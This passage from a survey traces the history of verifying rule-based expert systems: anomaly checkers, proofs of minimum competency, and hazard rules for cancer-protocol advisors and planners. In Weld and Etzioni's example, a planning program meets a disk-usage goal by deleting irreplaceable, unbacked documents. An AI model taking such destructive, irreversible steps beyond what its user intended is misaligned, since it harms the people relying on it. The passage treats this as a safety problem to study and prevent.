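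The checker treated every combination without a rule as a gap. It could print the missing rule in English with the dose left blank, and the specialist either filled in the dose or explained why the combination made no sense. One such discussion led the engineers to replace several yes-or-no items with a single item that had several values. While the group was building ONCOCIN, the checker found gaps where the cancer specialist had overlooked rules. It also found conflicts and redundancies, most of them in rules entered under the wrong context. Suwa and colleagues gave no totals, so the size of the benefit is unknown, but they reported that both engineers and specialists found the tables much easier to read than the separate rules.

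The checker could also examine only the rules affected by a recent change. This partly answered Jan Aikins's 1976 question about whether a doctor in Boston could safely add a rule to MYCIN. The checker could detect when a new rule contradicted an old one, but not whether the new rule was medically sound.

### Six kinds of anomaly

At Lockheed, Tin Nguyen and his colleagues took up the idea for the company's own expert system shell. Their program, CHECK, appeared in 1985 in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*. By 1987 it could handle rules for both backward and forward chaining, as *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes. Between them, the Stanford and Lockheed programs looked for these anomalies, illustrated here with invented rules:

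- Conflict: "if the pump is hot, stop it" and "if the pump is hot, keep it running".
- Redundancy: "if the pump is hot, stop it", entered twice under different numbers.
- Subsumption: "if the pump is hot, stop it" and "if the pump is hot and noisy, stop it", where the longer rule adds nothing.
- Circularity: "if the pump is worn, it leaks" and "if the pump leaks, it is worn".
- Unreachable conclusion: "if the pump is hot, the bearing is wron", where a misspelling prevents any other rule from using the result.
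- Missing rule: there is a rule for a hot pump with the valve open and none for a hot pump with the valve shut.

Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, treated anomalies as symptoms that did not always indicate an error, so somebody still had to find the cause. The longer pump rule might be unnecessary but harmless. Or the engineer might have left a condition out of the shorter rule, which should have read "if the pump is hot and the backup is working, stop it". The checker would then report a superfluous rule when the actual error was a missing condition. Some engineers also write overlapping rules on purpose, so that a general rule can serve as a default when a more specific one fails. Preece and colleagues wanted the checker to warn about these too, because the arrangement works only if the inference engine tries the specific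 rule first, and somebody might later move the rules to a different engine.

A checker can recognise from form alone that "pregnant" and "not pregnant" are contradictory, but it can detect that "male" and "pregnant" exclude each other only if a specialist has declared it. Lockheed's later system EVA, which Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues designed to check programs written in any expert system shell, accepted such declarations. It could therefore find more than CHECK, but how much more depended on how many of these facts people had remembered to declare.

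### Contradictions spread over several rules

The early checkers looked for contradictions by comparing rules two at a time. Rushby used five rules to show why this was not enough:

- If P or Q, then A.
- If Q or R, then B.
- If A and B, then T.
- If A, then D.
- If B, then not D.

Suppose these rules advise the crew of an aircraft. P is a report of flames, Q of smoke and R of fumes. A means there is a fire, B means the air is bad, T means the pilot should land, and D means the crew should close the vents. When somebody reports smoke, the program concludes that there is a fire and that the air is bad, so it advises the crew both to close the vents and not to close them. CHECK and the similar programs would find nothing wrong with any pair of these rules. Only the last two have opposite conclusions, and their conditions, fire and bad air, look unrelated because the link between them, a report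 of smoke, appears only in the rules above them.

Kirstie Bellman and Donald Walter devised a test for whole sets of rules, which Rushby restated in ordinary logic. The analyst first collects everything that can lead to each conclusion, traced back to the inputs. Here D follows from P or Q, and not-D follows from Q or R. The analyst then asks whether both could be true at once:

(P or Q) and (Q or R).

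The rules are consistent about D only if no possible input makes this expression true. Q alone makes it true, and so do P and R together. A report of flames and fumes without smoke would therefore produce the same contradiction. A person reading the rules could easily miss this case even after noticing the problem with smoke.

The same approach finds gaps. If the analyst uses "or" to join the conditions for every possible value of an item, the result should be true for all inputs. In an example from Bellman and Walter, an item could be high, medium or false, depending on a yes-or-no condition and a whole number. When the condition was false, the rules covered numbers above 20, from 7 to 20, and below 6, but not 6. Rushby gave the problem to a theorem prover at SRI, which could not prove that the rules covered every case. After he changed "less than 6" to "at most 6", it found a proof in a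 couple of seconds. Such errors are easy to overlook, and a handful of test cases would probably not include the number 6.

Allen Ginsberg of AT&T Bell Laboratories automated a related method in 1987 in a program called KB-Reducer. It starts with the rules that depend only on inputs and works upwards, recording the smallest sets of inputs that produce each conclusion. In the aircraft example, it would record {flames} and {smoke} for closing the vents, and {smoke} and {fumes} for not closing them. It then compares the records for conclusions that exclude each other. Because {smoke} appears in both, it reports a contradiction. It also reports flames and fumes as a potential contradiction, unless somebody has declared that they never occur together.

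The difficulty with this method is the number of combinations. Each input can be present, absent or irrelevant, so n inputs allow up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs. Ginsberg argued that real rule bases would hardly ever come near this limit, because specialists do not write rules that distinguish so many cases. KB-Reducer took ten hours of computing to check 570 rules and generated 35,000 combinations. Boeing later ran an extended version on seven of its own systems and found various faults. None of the seven systems came near the worst case. Preece notes that KB-Reducer's original method for finding redundant rules was incorrect, because the result depended on the order in which the program processed the rules.

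Ginsberg also saw that "consistent" means something different for a rule base than it does in logic. Logicians call a set of statements consistent if they can all be true at once. The rules "if the pump is hot, stop it" and "if the pump is hot, keep it running" pass this test, because both are true whenever the pump is cold. An engineer needs the stronger guarantee that no realistic input leads to contradictory advice. Whether rules contradict each other also depends on the inference engine, because some engines treat anything they cannot prove as false and others stop at the first rule that works.

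Rushby complained that none of the published checkers came with a formal definition of consistency or completeness. He accepted that they found a significant number of problems in typical rule bases, which the checkers' builders took as proof of their value. But he thought this might equally show that rules were a dangerously unstructured way to write down knowledge. If such crude tools found this many faults, many deeper ones could remain. Both interpretations can be true, since a checker can be useful even if the rule base is still untrustworthy afterwards.

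### How badly can it fail?

Checking rules against one another cannot establish that they are safe. In *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a paper for an August workshop, Rushby (1988) wrote that for many systems the important question was "how badly can it fail?" rather than how well it worked. This was most obvious where safety was at stake, but he thought it applied wherever a failure could do harm out of proportion to the benefits of normal operation.

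His NASA report of the same year turned the question into a way of writing requirements. Rushby accepted that builders could not specify everything in advance and divided the requirements accordingly:

- Service requirements cover the ordinary software, such as the format of the input and output, the speed and the explanations that the program must provide. Builders could state these as exactly as for any other program.
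- Desired competency requirements describe how well the system should perform, for example that it should diagnose faults in a certain machine as well as the factory's experts. These might have to remain vague.
- Minimum competency requirements describe how badly the system is allowed to perform. Rushby hoped that builders could often make these precise even when the desired competency was vague.

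His example was AALPS, the Automated Air Load Planning System, an expert system from SRI that planned how to load an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. A good plan uses the space well, but the best plan is hard to define and even harder to recognise. The danger is much easier to define. If the crew drops equipment by parachute, heavy loads can unbalance the aircraft as they move through it and leave. The minimum competency requirement is therefore that the aircraft's trim stays within certain limits at every stage of unloading in flight. A second, conventional program can check this by calculating the centre of gravity at each stage of a plan. Somebody could also prove mathematically that AALPS never produces an unbalanced plan, which would make these checks unnecessary.

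This works because a bad loading plan is easy to recognise. Rushby's harder case was identifying aircraft. Everything known about telling friend from enemy may already be in the rule base, leaving no independent standard to compare it with. He suggested that builders could still set partial requirements, for example that an aircraft whose fire-control radar has locked on to you is hostile, whatever the other evidence. He repeated a claim that British ships in the Falklands war had not classed incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because the missiles' radar signature belonged to France, an ally.

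The radar requirement would stop a ship from ignoring an attacker, but it might also make the ship fire on an ally who locked on in error. Somebody has to decide which of these serious mistakes is worse, the kind of value judgement that had worried the Boden working party. A minimum competency requirement can also be too easy to meet. A program could avoid ever unbalancing an aircraft by leaving every one empty, so a safety requirement is useful only alongside some requirement that the program do its job.

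Rushby recognised that his approach went against the spirit of some AI research. Purists held that AI programs should not have to be consistent or complete, because people are neither. He thought this argument might be valid in research but was unacceptable for a program that advised pilots in an emergency. He concluded that software with the strictest requirements should behave least like AI.

### A proof about groceries

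To show what a proof of minimum competency might look like, Rushby took three rules from a textbook example by Patrick Winston, in which a program packs groceries into bags:

- The large-item rule puts a large item into a bag that is empty or holds large items, provided the bag is not full.
- The medium-item rule does the same for medium items and bags of medium items.
- The small-item rule puts a small item into any bag that is not full.

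Winston had not defined "full", so Rushby supplied a definition. A bag is full when it holds six large items, twelve medium items, twenty-four small items, or a mixture that takes up the same space. The heaviest large item weighs 4 lb, and the heaviest medium and small items weigh 2 lb each. A bag may break if it holds 30 lb or more, so the minimum competency requirement is that every bag always weighs less than 30 lb.

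Testing every possible order is infeasible. The shop in the example sells six products, so there are about 8 × 10⁷⁷ cases for orders of up to 100 items. A proof by induction avoids running any of them. It first shows that the starting state is safe, since all the bags are empty. It then shows that no rule can turn any safe state into an unsafe one. If both steps succeed, the program can never reach an unsafe state.

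The large-item rule applies only when the bag holds at most five large items, which weigh at most 5 × 4 = 20 lb. Adding another brings the total to at most 24 lb, so the rule preserves the limit. The medium-item rule applies when the bag holds at most eleven medium items, which weigh at most 11 × 2 = 22 lb, and adding another also brings the total to at most 24 lb.

The small-item rule fails because it can overload a bag. Fourteen small items of 2 lb each weigh 28 lb, which is still safe, and the bag has room for ten more. The rule therefore allows a fifteenth item, which brings the weight to 30 lb. Rushby suggested using stronger bags or adding a condition to the rule.

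None of the anomaly checks would have found this fault, because the three rules do not contradict or duplicate one another. "Full" refers to space, but the danger comes from weight. The proof revealed this because it required an exact definition of a word that had seemed clear enough. Rushby considered this one of the main benefits of formal verification, which had recently exposed major flaws in a published proof about synchronising computer clocks.

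The two successful steps depend on assumptions about the shop. Rushby read "a bag with large items" as a bag that holds only large items, and he assumed that no large item weighs more than 4 lb. If the shop began to sell 5 lb bags of flour, six of them would weigh 30 lb, and the large-item rule would no longer be safe even though nobody had changed it. The proof would still be mathematically valid, but its assumption about item weights would be false.

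### Rules derived from a model

Rushby wanted knowledge engineers to build an explicit model of how a machine works, check the model, and derive the rules from it, because he thought the rules themselves were the wrong thing to check for safety. He compared rules to assembly language, the low-level code in which programmers once wrote directly for the computer. It runs efficiently but is hard to scrutinise. Conventional programmers had learned to write and check more readable code, which a compiler then translated.

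His evidence came from an engineer named Pearce, who described two expert systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's electrical power supply. Knowledge engineers had written the rules of one by hand. A program had generated the rules of the other from a qualitative model, a description of how the parts affect one another without exact numbers. The results favoured the model:

| | Hand-written rules | Rules generated from a model |
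|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 110 | 75 |
| Faults flagged by a rule checker | 7 | 0 |
| Simulated failures diagnosed correctly | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

The generated system also took half as long to develop. But the comparison covered only one satellite and fourteen simulated failures, and the two systems differed on only four of them. If the systems were equally good, all four differences would favour the same system about one time in eight by chance. We also cannot tell from the totals whether the seven flagged faults caused the four wrong diagnoses. Finally, the simulator is itself a model of the satellite, so if the people who wrote it and those who wrote the qualitative model had overlooked the same kind of failure, the test could not have exposed it.

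Pearce's comparison suggests that the method is promising but does not show how much better it is in general. Rushby went much further than this evidence supports, recommending that developers abandon rule-based expert systems that lack a causal model, at least for critical applications. He argued, among other things, that users were unlikely to trust a system that could not give causal explanations of its behaviour, and that a model gives reviewers something coherent to examine.

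Rushby's recommendation is easiest to follow when an expert system's subject is a machine, because somebody designed the machine and knows how it works. In medicine, he acknowledged, even the experts' knowledge may be fairly superficial, and he saw little prospect of medical systems going beyond rules. Taken strictly, the recommendation would have excluded most of them from critical work, which he was willing to accept. People also work without explicit models, but they have common sense and some awareness of their own limits, and society forgives them some errors that it does not forgive in machines. Systems built from specialists' "war stories" might be interesting research, he wrote, but they were not ready for serious use.

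### Evidence counted twice

The proofs and consistency tests are simplest when a conclusion is either true or false. ONCOCIN's checker could rely on this because its rules used no certainty factors, and Preece and colleagues left certainty factors out of their definitions. Many other expert systems used certainty factors, which could turn an otherwise harmless anomaly into a real error.

A duplicated rule is the simplest case. ONCOCIN stopped after the first rule that set a dose, so a duplicate changed nothing until somebody edited one copy and forgot the other. Suwa and colleagues pointed out that a program that adds up evidence will count the same information twice if a rule is duplicated. Under MYCIN's formula, a rule with a certainty factor of 0.6 that appears twice gives a combined factor of 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. Subsumed rules can also cause double counting, but a specialist may have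 meant the more specific rule to add a little weight, and a checker that finds the overlap cannot determine whether it was intended.

The main objection to certainty factors is that rules can count the same evidence twice even when they do not look like duplicates. Suppose that one in five patients at a clinic has meningitis, and that a stiff neck and pain in bright light are each four times as common among them as among the other patients. The odds of meningitis start at 1 to 4, and a stiff neck raises them to 4 to 4, a probability of 50 per cent. If the two findings are independent within each group of patients, finding both raises the odds to 16 to 4, or 80 per cent. If the same irritation always causes both, so that every patient has either both or neither, the second finding adds no information and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

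MYCIN's formula has no term for the relation between two findings, so it would combine the same two certainty factors in the same way whether or not the findings were related. Comparing the rules would not reveal the connection between "stiff neck" and "pain in bright light" either, because it is a medical fact that the wording does not show. An engineer who knows of the connection can put both findings into one rule with a single factor. This is manageable for two findings, but a separate factor for every combination would take 7 rules for three findings and 1,023 for ten. Builders accepted the simple formula partly because the alternatives required numbers that specialists could not supply.

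### Small changes to the input

Since a complete proof was usually infeasible, Rushby advised testers to make small, systematic changes to their test cases and watch for large changes in the output. This form of sensitivity analysis addresses the fragility that he thought caused much of the distrust of AI software. Testers should vary the facts, any certainty the user attaches to them, and the certainty factors in the rules. Clancey and Cooper had varied the certainty factors in MYCIN's rules by rounding them.

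The method also saves specialists' time. They take a long time to judge a program's advice, so a project may have only a few cases with agreed answers. A tester can produce dozens of variations on each case and ask a specialist to review only those where the advice changes sharply.

Testing whether small changes to a case alter the advice assumes that similar cases should receive similar advice, but two illnesses with nearly the same symptoms may need quite different treatment. Rushby answered that even then he would expect some further evidence to distinguish them, so a diagnosis that depended on one small detail would still be worth checking. Advice that is consistently wrong is harder to deal with. MYCIN, for example, might give the same wrong advice for a cholera patient through every small change to the case.

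Rushby wanted testers to vary the order of the rules, because the user sees only the result of the order the engine happens to choose. He proposed a test mode in which the engine follows every successful path and reports all the answers. The shells of the time had no such mode, although some let testers repeat a case with different methods of choosing between rules. If the answers differed, someone had to decide whether they were all acceptable.

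Other researchers designed tests to find particular kinds of mistake. In his Generic Testing Method, which Preece describes, Lance Miller assumed that earlier checks had removed the gross errors, so any remaining error was likely to be a slightly wrong number or "less than" in place of "at most". For each numerical condition, the tester tries the exact boundary, a value just on either side, and an extreme value in each direction. A test at the boundary would have found the missing 6 in Bellman and Walter's example. But a rule with three such conditions needs up to 5³ = 125 tests, and one with six needs more than 15,000. Miller therefore ranked faults by seriousness and put basic safety first. Testers were to ask specialists which actions could cause harm, such as opening a spacecraft's airlock without being certain that everyone inside was wearing a spacesuit, and look for those first.

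### Checkers in the 1990s

Rushby continued the work on proof for NASA with Alan Whitehurst, a colleague at SRI. *Formal verification of AI software* (Rushby and Whitehurst, 1989) developed the formal definition of consistency that Rushby had found missing the year before. They also identified two ways of specifying expert systems formally, each for a different class of system. One was constraint satisfaction, which suits problems like loading an aircraft, where any plan within stated limits is acceptable. The other was model inversion, which suits diagnosis. A model of a machine predicts the symptoms that each fault would cause, and the diagnostic program works backwards from the symptoms to the fault.

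Progress was slow. Several groups adapted methods of proof from conventional software, but Preece found that nearly all of them had used these methods only on "toy" systems, such as the grocery packer and a program for noughts and crosses. The exception was an IBM project that applied an adapted version of the company's own development method to a program of industrial size. Even small proofs took a great deal of effort, despite help from software, and researchers still struggled to obtain the specifications that proofs require.

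Anomaly checkers were used on working systems. Preece wrote the first version of COVER in Britain to check a medical expert system, then developed it further with colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal, under a contract with Bell Canada. COVER works in three stages, ordered by how much computation they need. It first runs simple integrity checks, such as whether the program can ever establish each condition in a rule, then compares rules in pairs, and finally examines whole chains of rules. This order also makes the reports easier to use. One duplicated rule can produce a redundant chain everywhere its conclusion is used, so an engineer who removes the duplicate first avoids a long list of repeated warnings.

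Preece and his colleagues ran COVER on systems from Bell Canada, NASA, the manufacturer 3M and the British health services, and found faults. The integrity checks, which are the simplest, detected the highest percentage of them. This supports running the simple checks on every rule base. It also suggests that many working systems contained elementary mistakes, which fits Rushby's more pessimistic interpretation.

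To find missing rules, COVER checks only combinations of items that the existing rules already connect. It dropped ONCOCIN's assumption that every combination of conditions needs a rule, which produces a huge number of meaningless suggestions in a large system. This makes the reports much shorter, but if the engineer never thought to connect two items, COVER may never report a missing rule that involves both. For example, an engineer who did not know that one drug interferes with another would write no rule that mentioned both, and COVER would be unlikely to detect the omission.

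Preece regarded the inability to detect false rules as a basic limit of all programs that check rule bases, since they can inspect the form of the rules but have no knowledge of the world. A rule base can therefore be consistent and still be false. If the cancer specialist had misread the protocol and made every cytoxan dose in ONCOCIN ten times too high, the rules could still have had no conflicts or gaps. A minimum competency requirement that set a maximum dose would catch this error, but only if its author had got the dose right.

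## Systems that reason about hazards as they act

Developers apply checkers and proofs to an expert system before anyone uses it, but some hazards depend on a particular patient's condition at the time. John Fox and his colleagues at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund wanted the program itself to contain a description of the hazards in its field and to reason about them as it worked. In Seattle, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni made a similar proposal for programs that plan and carry out their own actions.

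### Experts and calculations

Fox argued in the 1990 editorial that it was not enough to use human experts as the model, as most builders did. Decades of psychological research had shown that people judge probabilities badly, hold inconsistent preferences and lose track of relevant facts when there are too many to consider. Experts share these weaknesses, so a program that faithfully copies an expert may also copy the expert's mistakes.

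Classical decision theory offers a standard that does not depend on how experts behave. It assigns every outcome a probability and a value, and recommends the action with the best average result. Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent chance of a serious infection. A physician scores the harm of leaving the infection untreated at 100, and the harm of an antibiotic that would cure it at 10. Waiting has an expected harm of 0.3 × 100 = 30 and treatment has a harm of 10, so the theory recommends treatment. This is sound if the numbers are right. But if the patient then mentions an allergy to the drug, the calculation cannot account for the allergy until somebody adds a new outcome and new numbers. Fox objected that classical procedures are inflexible when something unanticipated happens, and may therefore need a person to watch them closely.

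Fox thought good experts had the flexibility that the theory lacked. While most researchers studied experts' errors, the psychologist James Shanteau had studied what made experts competent. He found that they knew when to make an exception to a rule, which decisions to leave alone and how much they knew. Fox wanted decision systems to have similar abilities. He thought a system should recognise that a decision is needed, identify its type, choose a strategy, work out the options, and revise any of these when new information arrives.

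A program can revise a decision in this way only if it records how it reached that decision. Fox therefore wanted the program to be able to examine everything he wanted its supervisor to see, including the method in use and its justification and known limits. The same record would let the program correct itself and let a skilled supervisor see when to override the program. These were requirements for a future theory, and the editorial did not describe a program that met them.

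### Sound advice that does harm

Fox returned to the subject in a 1993 paper, *On the soundness and safety of expert systems*. The next year, his group spoke at a London colloquium on knowledge-based systems for safety-critical uses. Their paper, *Expert systems for safety-critical applications* (Fox, Hammond and colleagues, 1994), distinguished intrinsic safety from what it called consequential safety. Intrinsic safety concerns the integrity of the knowledge base and of the functions that use it, which rule checkers and proofs examine. Consequential safety concerns the effects of following the system's advice, which may be dangerous even without any demonstrable error, because knowledge of the field is incomplete or its limits are unknown. MYCIN's advice for the cholera patient was consequentially unsafe. Soundness is therefore necessary for safety but not sufficient.

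The colloquium paper came out of a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions). Tech Monitor reported that the project had a budget of £1.3 million over three years from a British government programme on safety-critical systems. The cancer charity and Queen Mary and Westfield College worked on logical reasoning about safety, while the software company Integral Solutions worked on a general tool for building decision systems. Lloyd's Register, which inspects ships and industrial plant, was interested in how to assess such software, and the law firm Masons was interested in who would be liable for it. The partners planned to collect general safety rules from real applications, design a decision procedure that would apply those rules explicitly, and adapt formal methods to check the knowledge bases.

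### Rules from cancer protocols

Cancer treatment was a good place to look for safety rules because the treatment itself is dangerous. Chemotherapy suppresses the bone marrow, which exposes patients to infection and bleeding, and often only a narrow range of doses will fight the tumour without threatening the patient's life. A clinic might follow as many as 40 trial protocols of 30 to 50 pages each. *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994) treats every decision an oncologist makes as safety-critical.

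Peter Hammond and three colleagues studied many of these protocols and talked to clinic and pharmacy staff. They noticed that warnings about quite different drugs often had the same form. Hammond, Harris and colleagues, in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, give four general rules, which in plain words are:

- Prevention: if a necessary part of the treatment has a hazardous effect, perform any action that helps to avoid the effect and is compatible with the plan. Patients receive extra fluids before chemotherapy, for example, because vomiting may dehydrate them.
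- Warning: if it would be hazardous to carry out a necessary action incorrectly, warn the staff. Adriamycin, for example, must not leak out of the vein.
- Aggravation: do not perform an action that makes a hazardous effect of necessary treatment worse or more likely, if there is an alternative that doesn't. Cisplatin can damage the kidneys, so physicians should avoid antibiotics such as gentamicin, which can damage them too, during the treatment and immediately afterwards.
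- Interference: do not perform an action that makes necessary treatment less effective, if the action is unnecessary or has an alternative. Aspirin weakens one form of interferon, and indomethacin does not.

The general form saves writing. Suppose 10 cancer drugs and 20 other drugs can harm the kidneys. Without the aggravation rule, an engineer would have to write 200 separate warnings, one for each pair. With it, the engineer enters 30 facts about single drugs, and the program can derive the warnings, including any for pairs that nobody had thought about. The general form helps less with other hazards. One hormone suspension must be shaken well before use, while a drug that stimulates white blood cells must not be shaken, and no general rule could supply either fact.

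Hammond's group built the rules into OaSiS, a system that advised on cancer protocols and drew heavily on ONCOCIN. In *OaSiS*, Hammond (1994) describes the system as a graphical program written in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical statements. OaSiS suggested a treatment, and if the physician changed it, the program checked the change against the aggravation and interference rules.

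Ordinary logic was too weak to express some of what the protocols said. "The patient has received fluids" is either true or false, but a protocol also says that the patient *must* receive fluids, which can be true when nobody has yet given any. The group therefore experimented with a modal logic, which adds symbols for such distinctions. Theirs could mark an action as safe, recommended, authorised, obligatory or preferable to another, and state when something happened. They had a procedure for translating most of these statements into ordinary logic so that a program could draw conclusions from them, but it did not cover preferences, or the obligations that a program needed if it was to require a precaution.

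The four rules also treat "hazardous" as yes-or-no. As written, the prevention rule would require a burdensome precaution against a rare side effect just as firmly as an easy one against a common danger. The aggravation rule applies only if a safer alternative exists. This condition sensibly stops the program from forbidding the only drug that might save a patient, but it leaves the physician without help in the hardest cases, where every option is harmful.

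### One decision from start to finish

Fox and Subrata Das put safety reasoning into a general account of decisions in their book *Safe and Sound* (2000). *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (Fox, 2001), an announcement to other researchers, says that they chose logic as their foundation because their programs were for real patients and they wanted some guarantee of quality. The book also presents PROforma, a language for specifying such programs. Its decision cycle is known as the "domino" model. *A canonical theory of dynamic decision-making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) explains the model with a patient who is losing weight for no obvious reason. The model works the same way for a patient on chemotherapy. In a simplified case, a patient in hospital for a course of cisplatin develops a urinary infection, and the physicians decide to continue the course.

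1. Beliefs. The program records that the patient is receiving cisplatin, has an infection and has healthy kidneys.
2. Goals. The infection leads to a new goal, to choose a treatment for it.
3. Options. The program searches its knowledge of drugs and finds two candidates, gentamicin and another antibiotic, B.
4. Arguments. Gentamicin works against the bacterium and the ward has it in stock, but it has to be injected. B also works, but costs more. A simple way to compare the two is to subtract the number of arguments against each from the number in favour. Gentamicin scores 2 − 1 = 1 and B scores 1 − 1 = 0.
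5. Commitment. The program is about to commit to gentamicin when the aggravation rule vetoes it. Cisplatin is necessary and can damage the kidneys, gentamicin makes the damage more likely, and B does not. The program commits to B.
6. Plan. The program adds B to the treatment plan. The prevention rule applies here too and requires an action, extra fluids before each dose of cisplatin.
7. Action. The staff carry out each step once its preconditions hold, so a nurse starts the cisplatin only after the fluids. If a blood test then shows that the kidneys are failing, the result becomes a new belief and the cycle begins again. The program may postpone or drop the remaining doses.

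A veto differs from a strong argument because no number of advantages can outweigh it. If the program had counted kidney damage as one more argument against gentamicin, the two drugs would have tied at 0, and any further small advantage, such as a more convenient dose, would have made gentamicin the choice again. Hammond's group put the veto at the point of commitment, where OaSiS tested each proposed change before adding it to the record of agreed decisions.

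The program also needs a rule for when to stop collecting information. Fox and colleagues would let it commit to a choice once no further information it could obtain would change its preferred option, or once the drawbacks of collecting more would outweigh those of a wrong choice. The second condition requires someone to quantify how bad a wrong choice would be. Such figures are often hard to obtain, which was one of their complaints about classical decision theory.

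The proposal also leaves some doubt about whether the physician or the program makes the final decision. Fox wrote in the editorial that a skilled supervisor should have overriding control where practical. Hammond and colleagues wrote that if a physician's change proved unsuitable, a safer alternative should replace it. The program should prevail if the physician has simply forgotten about the cisplatin, but not if the physician knows that this bacterium resists B. The program cannot distinguish these cases unless the physician can enter the reason and the program can evaluate it. The cancer protocols even ruled out some reasons for changing treatment. For example, physicians were not to reduce the dose of one drug because of a raised level of bilirubin in the blood. Hammond's group had not yet decided how to represent these excluded reasons.

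### Files on a disk

Weld and Etzioni worked on planners, programs that are given a goal and find a sequence of actions to reach it, without a specialist's rules to copy. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of the paper's examples, a program was told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and did so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. The person who gave the instruction had not thought to mention the documents.

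Their remedy was to give the planner standing constraints of two kinds. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that no action may make false. If W₀ is the state of the world before the plan begins, and Wⱼ is the state after action j, the definition is:

if C is true in W₀, then C must be true in every Wⱼ.

For the disk, C could be "this file is on tape or still on the disk", applied to each file separately. The planner doesn't have to make C true where it was false at the start. If a user wants certain files to be private and one of them is already public, the planner must not expose the others, but it doesn't have to make that one private. This makes the constraint easier to satisfy. It also means that constraints can never contradict each other, since a planner that does nothing satisfies them all.

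Before adding an action to its plan, the planner compares each effect of the action with each constraint. Deleting a paper removes it from the disk, which violates the constraint if the paper is not on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

- Disavow the threat, if the harmful effect was already true at the start. This would apply if the paper had already gone from the disk.
- Confront it, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false. A planner might switch off an option that makes a command delete the original after copying it.
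- Evade it, by making the constraint true in another way. Here the planner can copy the paper to tape first.
- Refuse the action and look for another way to free some space.

If the only way to reach the goal is to destroy documents that have no backup, the planner does not carry out the order. The weaker constraint, "restore", lets the planner make temporary changes. For example, it may decompress old mail files to search them, provided it compresses them again. The user's goal takes priority over this constraint, so the planner will leave a file uncompressed if the goal requires it.

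The planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal and then adds steps to clean up. This can fail if the method it chose makes a mess that can't be undone, even though another method would have made none. Going back to try the alternatives would solve this, but in the worst case the planner would have to search every way of reaching the goal. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter the problem in the cases they tried, and thought this was because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible.

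Checking an action against a constraint takes little computing time, which grows with the number of effects multiplied by the number of terms in the constraint. An action with 10 effects and a constraint with 2 terms need about 20 comparisons, and 100 such constraints need about 2,000. Constraints can still lengthen the search, because the planner may have to look much further for a safe plan and in some cases may never stop. Weld and Etzioni accepted this because the main alternative, scoring every outcome as decision theory does, might force a planner to examine all possible plans to find the best. Fox's group also moved away from decision theory, but Fox's criticism was that it was inflexible.

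A strict ban on harmful actions works better for managing disk space than for treating cancer. If the planner cannot delete anything, the disk stays full, but another can be bought. A ban on damaging bone marrow would rule out most chemotherapy, and leaving the patient untreated is also dangerous. Hammond's rules allow the damage and require precautions against it. Weld and Etzioni knew that their constraints could not express such trade-offs. They left open how much harm a plan should be allowed to do to reach its goal, and how to handle resources that it has to use up.

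### Who writes the hazards down

Both proposals move the difficulty from the program's conclusions to its list of hazards, which people have to write. Hammond's group wrote the general rules after studying the protocols, but someone also had to enter facts about each drug and keep them up to date. Weld and Etzioni expected users to have different ideas of harm, so each user would supply constraints. Someone also had to list every change each action could cause. If the description of the delete command omitted that it also removed the index to the user's mail, a constraint protecting the index would not help.

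Systems reasoned about hazards during use because designers cannot remove them all beforehand, yet most of the knowledge about hazards still comes from work done beforehand. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, made this dependence explicit by asking developers to begin with a systematic search for hazards and to treat each one they found as an obligation that the design must meet. They also suggested adding "guardian" functions to watch the system in use, flag unusual events, and step in if a decision looked inappropriate or nobody had acted on a clinical hazard. The general rules can find dangerous combinations that nobody foresaw, but only if somebody has recorded the separate effects.

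McCarthy's cholera patient shows a gap in Hammond's four rules. Unlike MYCIN's rules, they can represent the harm that a treatment may do, but each begins with an action in the treatment plan. In cholera the danger comes from the disease, so none of the four would prompt the program to replace the lost fluid. A fifth rule about the hazards of untreated symptoms would help and would be general enough to cover other diseases, but somebody would first have to notice that it was missing.

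A missing hazard leaves the program no worse than before, unless people trust it more because it has safety rules, but a false or incomplete rule can do direct harm. For example, extra fluids protect most patients on cisplatin but can be dangerous for someone with heart failure. The prevention rule checks whether the fluids are compatible with the treatment plan, so it will miss this danger unless the plan or the knowledge base accounts for the patient's heart failure. Fox and Thomson gave unusual combinations of conditions as one reason a well-made system can give bad advice even when it works as intended. They also pointed out that medical knowledge changes often and that nobody can prove a computer's version of it complete or correct. A guardian that uses the same knowledge base as the rest of the system would share its mistakes.

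A wrong rule can do more damage in a system that acts on its own than in one that advises a person. Robertson, in a guest editorial on knowledge-based systems and safety, argued that occasional inaccuracies may be acceptable in a system that supports an operator, but he did not extend this to systems that replace one. A physician who sees an order for extra fluids can cancel it for a patient with heart failure, but when a program deletes files on its own, nobody can step in before the files are gone.

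Weld and Etzioni considered a program that, like Fox and Thomson's guardian, would also protect people from their own mistakes. They expected users to find it extremely annoying. It might tidy up while somebody was still working, or neglect useful jobs because it spent all its time looking for danger. A hospital has stronger reasons to tolerate interruptions than someone tidying a disk, but physicians who receive many needless warnings may stop reading them.

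### How much was tried

In 1994 OaSiS was about to begin a preliminary evaluation in a cancer clinic, and Hammond and colleagues had no results from patients to report. They showed that the warnings in real protocols fitted a few general forms. This is evidence that the rules describe how oncologists already thought about safety, but not that a program applying them prevents injuries. Weld and Etzioni gave definitions, examples and an estimate of the computation required, but did not measure how often their planner avoided harm. They also assumed that the planner knew everything relevant about the starting state, that nothing else changed the world while it acted, and that every action had a predictable result. These assumptions are fairly reasonable for a disk with one user but false for a hospital ward. Weld and Etzioni called the need to relax them the most important question they had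 left open.

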